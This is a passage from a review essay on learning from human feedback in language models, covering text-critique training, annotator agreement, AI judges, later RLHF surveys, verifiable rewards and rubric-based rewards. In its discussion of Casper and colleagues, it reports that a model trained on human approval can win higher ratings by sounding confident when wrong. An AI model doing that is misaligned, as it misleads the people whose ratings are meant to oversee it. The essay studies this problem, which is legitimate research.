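Feedback of only "wrong" rules out one chain in 100,000. If the feedback identifies step 3 as the first mistake, steps 1 and 2 must be right and the learner can work through the options for step 3, so ten tries per step are enough. The result assumes that the learner understands the feedback and that the feedback isn't misleading, but real comments may not meet either condition.

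Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested the idea by having an 8-billion-parameter model attempt a task, receive a written critique and try again. The aim was to improve the model's first attempts, since users rarely supply critiques. They compared two ways of learning from the critiques. In self-distillation, the model learns to produce its improved second answer on the first attempt. In feedback modelling, it learns to predict the critique, as in the first term of the survey's joint-feedback loss. The baselines used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers.

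| First-attempt result | Before training | GRPO, reward only | GRPO, critique in the prompt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
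| WritingBench (score out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

This is partly because rewards are rare early in training. A model that solves one Binary Matrix puzzle in a thousand gets about one useful reward per thousand attempts, whereas every failed attempt can receive a critique. The critique's content also matters, since self-distillation did worse when the team replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

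The middle column fits poorly with the claim that method hardly matters. Here the model also received critiques, but on two of the three puzzles its first attempts were no better than with rewards alone. It had learned to use a critique when given one, but not to do without it. With similar feedback, the choice of method made a difference of about 50 percentage points.

However, some of the gain may come from the critic's knowledge rather than the format, because the critic was a language model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of the learner. Human comments might be vaguer or wrong more often.

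Two other projects used what real people wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on 14,000 logged conversations in which users had replied to a chatbot. Their method looks at how a user's next message o changes the model's opinion of each token in the previous response:

Aᵢ = log[pθ(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / pθ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

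In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so Aᵢ is negative for them and training makes them rarer. If a word's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, Aᵢ would be log 0.2, or about −1.6. When the user's next message is about something else, Aᵢ stays near zero and training barely changes the model.

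The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These conversations came from the roughly 3% of a larger collection that was kept because it seemed to contain feedback. With a random sample of the larger collection instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

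Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *WILDREWARD* why selection helps. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, about 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team used a language model to sort users' reactions by level of satisfaction, then trained a feedback model on 186,000 of them without preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter version scored well below the best conventional models on the benchmark RewardBench (86.0 against 95.1) but above all of them on the hard part of RM-Bench (69.7 against 62.8 for the next best), which tests whether style and length mislead a feedback model. Sorting comments into levels discards most of what users wrote, so this is better evidence that comments are plentiful than that their detail is useful.

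The most direct follow-up to the survey is in translation. The survey had listed MQM's error annotations among the underused formats, and in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), including Fernandes and Martins, turned error severity into a reward for each token. They used xCOMET, a metric that predicts the location and severity of errors, and weighted every token in an error span by the error's severity. In the earlier example about Portuguese food, a single score would penalize all eight words equally, whereas token-level rewards can penalize "worst" heavily, "are" lightly and the other six not at all. Ramos and colleagues report that token-level rewards produced better translations than sentence-level rewards, in both automatic and human evaluations, and made training steadier. The standard MQM weights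 did not work best as rewards, so the team adjusted them.

Even a little extra detail in the feedback seems to help. Ivison and colleagues trained on the same 60,908 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset twice, once using its overall scores and once using the average of separate scores for different qualities. Training on the averages did slightly better, 61.0 against 60.3.

The evidence therefore supports the survey's view that detailed feedback contains information that scores and rankings miss. Detailed feedback also remains underused. In 2026, Song and colleagues still describe one reward or one preference label per answer as the standard signal. But most of the newer detailed feedback comes from machines, and large experiments with comments that people wrote specifically to train a model are still scarce.

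### What reliable judgements cost

Fernandes and colleagues list six choices that anyone collecting feedback must make: how expert the annotators are, how long they stay on the project, what type of feedback they give, whether it is explicit or inferred from their behaviour, which platform to use, and which demographic groups to recruit. Experts are usually more reliable but cost considerably more. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had run a controlled study of how these choices affect the final model.

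The survey's strongest example is a 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues had professional translators and crowdworkers evaluate the same translation systems. The two groups ranked the systems in completely different orders, and the crowdworkers were less reliable than automatic metrics based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). A developer who relied on the crowdworkers could have chosen the wrong system. Older studies cited in the survey found that a few crowdworkers could replace an expert for some simpler tasks, such as recognizing the emotion in a text.

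Raw agreement rates make judgements look more reliable than they are, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures in the survey, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, the 73% agreement among Ouyang's labellers gives a kappa of 0.46, and the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers gives 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

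Whether more effort helps depends on why people disagree. If each crowdworker identifies the better of two texts 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 76% of the time, at five times the cost. But untrained annotators often rely on the same surface features, such as fluency, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't correct this. The preprint warns that a whole panel can agree and still be wrong. Training, clearer guidelines or experts can help with these shared errors.

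Sometimes annotators disagree because they want different things. The survey cites work showing that people from different backgrounds disagree about what counts as toxic, and treats some of this variation as a useful signal. Ivison and colleagues tested training on the preferences of one particular group, the volunteers who compare chatbots' answers on the public website Chatbot Arena. Training on their votes from 2024 raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The team suspects that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the votes may accurately record what the volunteers wanted, and more careful voting would not have fixed the problem.

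Peng and colleagues tested diversity more directly by building pairs of equal-sized datasets, with one dataset in each pair drawing on ten times as many users as the other. The feedback model trained on data from more users was consistently better. This supports the survey's advice to recruit a large and varied group to capture general preferences.

Their project also shows how much damage a few bad labels can do. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, which taught the feedback model to dislike refusals. The researchers had a language model find and correct these cases, and it fixed only about 572 of 186,000. Without the corrections, their smaller model's accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. (Its accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the corrections had a price.)

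The survey is right that reliable feedback takes effort, particularly for skilled work such as translation. But that effort no longer has to be human, and a small amount can be enough if it goes to the labels that matter most. A project's accounts also leave out harm to annotators. The survey cites evidence that long exposure to toxic content causes psychological harm, and a report in *TIME* about workers who labelled such text for $2 an hour or less.

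### Whether AI judges can replace people

The preprint gave two reasons to think that models might need far less human feedback. AI feedback was already working in systems such as *Constitutional AI*, and Zhou and colleagues had obtained good results from a small set of high-quality demonstrations without feedback. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because people still have to write or select the demonstrations.

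Among the later experiments, a pair of datasets from the AlpacaFarm project in Ivison and colleagues' comparison comes closest to a direct test. One has human preference labels and the other has labels from GPT-4.

| Labels | Comparisons | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
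| GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |

GPT-4's labels did slightly better than human labels overall but worse on safety. The comparison is imperfect because there were twice as many GPT-4 labels, and neither set improved the average much. It shows that AI labels were not obviously worse, but not that they are as good.

Other datasets provide stronger evidence for AI feedback. When Ivison and colleagues trained models on 60,908 examples from each dataset, the average score was 61.0 with UltraFeedback, 58.4 with Nectar, another synthetic dataset, and 57.8 with Anthropic's human preference data. But these datasets contain different prompts and responses, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that better responses alone could produce such a gap. Ivison and colleagues leave open whether high-quality human data could match the synthetic data. Settling the question would require human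 and AI labels for the same pairs of responses, in equal numbers, and people would then need to evaluate the resulting models.

Evaluation is also a problem, because AlpacaEval 2 and the creative-writing tests in Song and colleagues' study use language models as judges. If the judge that labels the training data and the judge that scores the results are biased toward the same style, the trained model will score higher than people would rate it. Logic puzzles and mathematics avoid this problem because a program can check the answers, and Song and colleagues' largest gains were on such puzzles.

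AI judges also depend on human feedback indirectly. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before it was used to label AlpacaFarm's comparisons. The preprint suggests that a model may need training on human feedback before it can give useful feedback itself. Results from Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a little support for this. Learning from users' messages worked best when the model could already interpret them well, and a version of Olmo 3 with preference training gained slightly more than one trained only on demonstrations (1.4 points against 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2). However, the largest gain on that benchmark came from one of the smallest models, so the pattern is uncertain.

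The preprint was probably right that AI feedback can greatly reduce the number of labels people have to supply. But none of these experiments measured how much human judgement a capable AI judge needs in its own training.

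## The survey's influence and the surveys that followed

OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, listed 38 citations of the journal version of *Bridging the Gap* in July 2026. The survey probably has more citations than this. An index can keep the preprint and the journal version as separate records, even though they have the same title and year, and citations of the preprint then don't count towards the journal version. Google Scholar normally groups a paper's versions under one entry, so its counts tend to be higher.

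A citation count also doesn't show what the citing authors took from the survey. They may have adopted its definition or axes, or only listed it as related work. Some later schemes look like the survey's without any sign that their authors borrowed from it.

### What later authors took from it

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback into ratings, rankings, language and a miscellaneous group, which are nearly the same four formats as in the survey, in the same order. It refers readers to Fernandes and colleagues for a discussion of feedback types in language generation, but doesn't say that the categories came from them. Scores, rankings and comments are fairly obvious kinds of feedback to collect, so the two teams could easily have arrived at the same list independently.

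Metz, Lindner and colleagues (*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) cite the survey as evidence that people mostly give language models simple evaluations, especially preferences. They also criticize it for treating feedback formats as a minor topic and without a common framework. The second criticism is partly unfair, because the function h covers every format through the choice of n and F. But the survey doesn't break the formats down into more basic properties, which Metz and colleagues do. Their formal definition builds on a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and a survey by Timo Kaufmann and three colleagues, rather than on h.

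Kaufmann's survey, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. It classes *Bridging the Gap* as a less comprehensive, domain-specific survey that covers some aspects of language generation outside the scope of Kaufmann's survey, such as using feedback models at generation time. *Bridging the Gap* does cover fewer applications, since Kaufmann's team also covers robotics, games and other control problems. However, Kaufmann's team concentrates on methods that learn a reward model and then train a system with it, so their survey gives little space to reranking, which doesn't train the system, or to the direct uses of feedback that take up much of the 2023 survey.

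In a table of earlier surveys, Kaufmann and colleagues mark *Bridging the Gap* as covering label collection and feedback beyond comparisons, partly covering applications and benchmarks, and not covering theory or reward-model training. Partial credit for reward-model training would have been fairer, because Fernandes and colleagues have a section on learning feedback models, including the pairwise loss, though Kaufmann's team covers the subject in much more depth, including how to test learned reward functions and how to reduce the number of labels needed. Kaufmann's team also gives partial credit for reward-model training to a 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues, although they describe it as mainly covering methods that learn *without* a reward model.

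Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a definition that could pass for a revision of h:

y = f(H, x, ε)

Here x is a batch of one or more outputs, H is the person judging them, ε is random noise and y is the resulting feedback. Because H and ε are both inputs, two annotators can disagree about the same outputs, and one annotator can give different answers on different days. The single function h allows for neither. The framework resembles the one in *Bridging the Gap*, but Casper's team base it partly on Christiano and colleagues' framework, and they released their paper less than three months after the survey's preprint.

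None of these four surveys adopts h or the four axes as its own framework. *Bridging the Gap* influenced them most clearly as a reference for the kinds of feedback people give to language systems. Other papers that cite it may use its scheme more fully.

### What the later surveys classify

Two surveys from 2026 cover newer work. Liu, Shi and Sun treat RLHF as a statistical problem and don't mention *Bridging the Gap* in their text. Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* covers training against written criteria.

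| Survey | What it classifies | What it adds to the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Problems with RLHF, by stage and by whether RLHF can solve them | Limits of human judgement; standards for disclosure |
| Metz and colleagues, 2024 | Human feedback, along nine dimensions | Seven measures of feedback quality; feedback on behaviour nobody has yet seen |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025 | RLHF methods in all fields | Choosing what to ask people; theory |
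| Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025 | Components of RLHF for language models | Analysis of why reward models fail on unfamiliar outputs |
| Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026 | Statistical problems in learning from comparisons | Models of how annotators differ; uncertainty |
| Shan and Shao, 2026 | Training methods that use written criteria | Rubrics as a source of reward |

Casper's team disagrees most with the journal version's conclusion that reliable judgements take more effort. They call a problem with RLHF tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if it requires another approach, though they admit the distinction is not sharp. They class careless mistakes by annotators as tractable, but the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because effort may not be enough. They cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed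 over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

They also consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled. A model trained on human approval can get higher ratings by sounding confident when it is wrong. In the survey's notation, overoptimization comes from the gap between the feedback model ĥ and the human judgement h. Misleading answers are rewarded because of a different gap, between h and the real quality of the output, so they would remain a problem even if ĥ predicted people's judgements perfectly.

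The statistical survey has more to offer on disagreement. One common approach adds a reliability parameter a for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred) = σ(a(r₁ − r₂))

In the earlier example of two summaries with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, an annotator with a = 3 prefers the first about 95% of the time, while one with a = 0.2 prefers it about 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The parameter a can represent differences in care or skill but not in what people want, because as long as a is positive, every annotator is more likely to prefer the same summary. Other researchers therefore fit rewards that depend on who is judging. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this leaves open whether the model should estimate an average preference, the preference of a subgroup or that of each individual.

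Both they and Kaufmann's team also give a good deal of space to active learning, which Fernandes and colleagues excluded. In the statistical version, the information gained from a comparison depends on how different the two outputs are and on the factor

p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first output. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. Other things being equal, then, asking about a pair that the feedback model can't yet separate is worth about five questions to which it almost knows the answer.

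Metz and colleagues based their nine dimensions of feedback on a survey of 141 papers, and one dimension separates feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests. In Fernandes et al.'s 2023 scheme, a thumbs-down from a chatbot's user and a "bad" label from a paid annotator have the same value, a 0 from the set {0, 1}. But the annotator has to judge whatever appears on the screen, whereas the user chooses when to react. A volunteered thumbs-down may therefore indicate a stronger opinion, and the answers that users don't rate may also be informative.

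*RLHF Deciphered* adds two findings that complicate the survey's comparison of formats. Fernandes and colleagues say that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, but Chaudhari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues in which annotators agreed no better on preferences than on ratings. They also cite Scheurer and colleagues, who found that writing a comment on a summary took only about three times as long as making a comparison. If a comment improves the model more than three comparisons would, collecting comments is a better use of annotators' time.

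### A program that checks the answer

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program scores each output. It may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run generated code on a set of tests. Liu, Shi and Sun write the reward as v(x, y), which is usually 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. This has the same form as the survey's simplest example of h, in which a person marks one output as good or bad.

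Three of the four axes can describe such a reward without change. Its format is numerical and its objective is task performance. Systems normally use it for reinforcement learning, although a system could also generate several programs during decoding and return one that passes the tests.

The scheme's modelling axis has no category for a test suite, which is not a human judge, a feedback model or a language model. The scheme needs another branch for automatic checks.

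This gap already existed in 2023. Chaudhari and colleagues note that earlier reinforcement learning for text more commonly used automatic metrics as rewards, such as the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE. They include these metrics under "computational feedback", in their miscellaneous group. Fernandes and colleagues discuss such metrics mainly as a poor way of evaluating text. That boundary was reasonable for a survey of human feedback, but it separates methods that train a model in almost the same way.

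Verifiable rewards still involve people, since somebody usually has to write the reference answer or the tests. But they do this before the model has produced anything, and h requires at least one output, so their work doesn't count as feedback. Demonstrations don't count for the same reason.

Replacing the person with a program also changes what makes training difficult. With human feedback, the main statistical problem is that judgements are noisy and people differ. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, verifiable rewards are often much less noisy, but successes may be rare. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and generates 16 answers to it. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the reward gives GRPO no training signal because no answer beats the group's average.

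A checker also measures only part of what people care about. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, and human feedback as still necessary for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

### A written rubric applied by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. Shan and Shao write the rubric for an input x as a set of criteria c₁ to c_K and calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

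r(x, y) = w₁s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

Each s is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The survey's example summary, "AI can change industries", leaves out the source's ethical concerns. Suppose a rubric gives one point for mentioning the effect on industries, two for mentioning the ethical concerns and one for keeping to a single sentence. The summary misses only the ethical concerns, so it gets two points out of four.

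The written comment in the survey identifies the same fault, but a person writes it after reading the summary, so it is a value of h. The rubric can exist before any summary does.

Where a rubric fits in the survey's taxonomy depends on who or what applies it. If people apply it, the result is ordinary multi-aspect feedback. In one case from the survey, Glaese and colleagues wrote rules for a chatbot and asked people whether its replies broke them. If a language model applies the rubric, the scores are AI feedback, like the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. If a program applies it, the scores belong in the missing branch for automatic checks. A single rubric can involve more than one of these. In the example, a program could count the sentences, but deciding whether the summary mentions ethical concerns requires a person or a language model.

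Under the scheme's definition, the person who wrote the rubric has given no feedback, even though that person may have influenced the trained model more than any annotator, because the criteria affect every score. Metz and colleagues handle this better. They count rules and principles as "descriptive" feedback, and they allow feedback on hypothetical as well as observed behaviour.

Shan and Shao add a distinction between general and specific criteria. They describe a constitution, such as the principles in *Constitutional AI*, as a prior distribution over criteria, and a rubric for a particular prompt as a draw from that distribution conditional on the prompt. The Bayesian language is mostly a way of organizing the field. Many of the methods they review generate one checklist per prompt without using probabilities, and Shan and Shao caution that not all the methods perform exact Bayesian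 inference.

Some newer systems also revise their rubrics as the model improves. The same output can then get different scores at different stages of training, so h would need to depend on time as well. Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the model together risks feedback loops, in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. A fixed h at least keeps the standard the same while the model changes.

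A modest revision would cover both rubrics and checking programs. The modelling axis could be split into two parts, one for what people supplied and one for what scores each new output. People might supply judgements of outputs, or standards written in advance, such as rubrics, tests and reference answers. The scorer might be a person, a trained feedback model, a language model acting as judge, or a program. RLHF with a reward model would then combine human judgements with a trained feedback model, while most verifiable rewards would combine a human standard with a program. If a language model both writes and applies the rubric, people may have supplied nothing directly.
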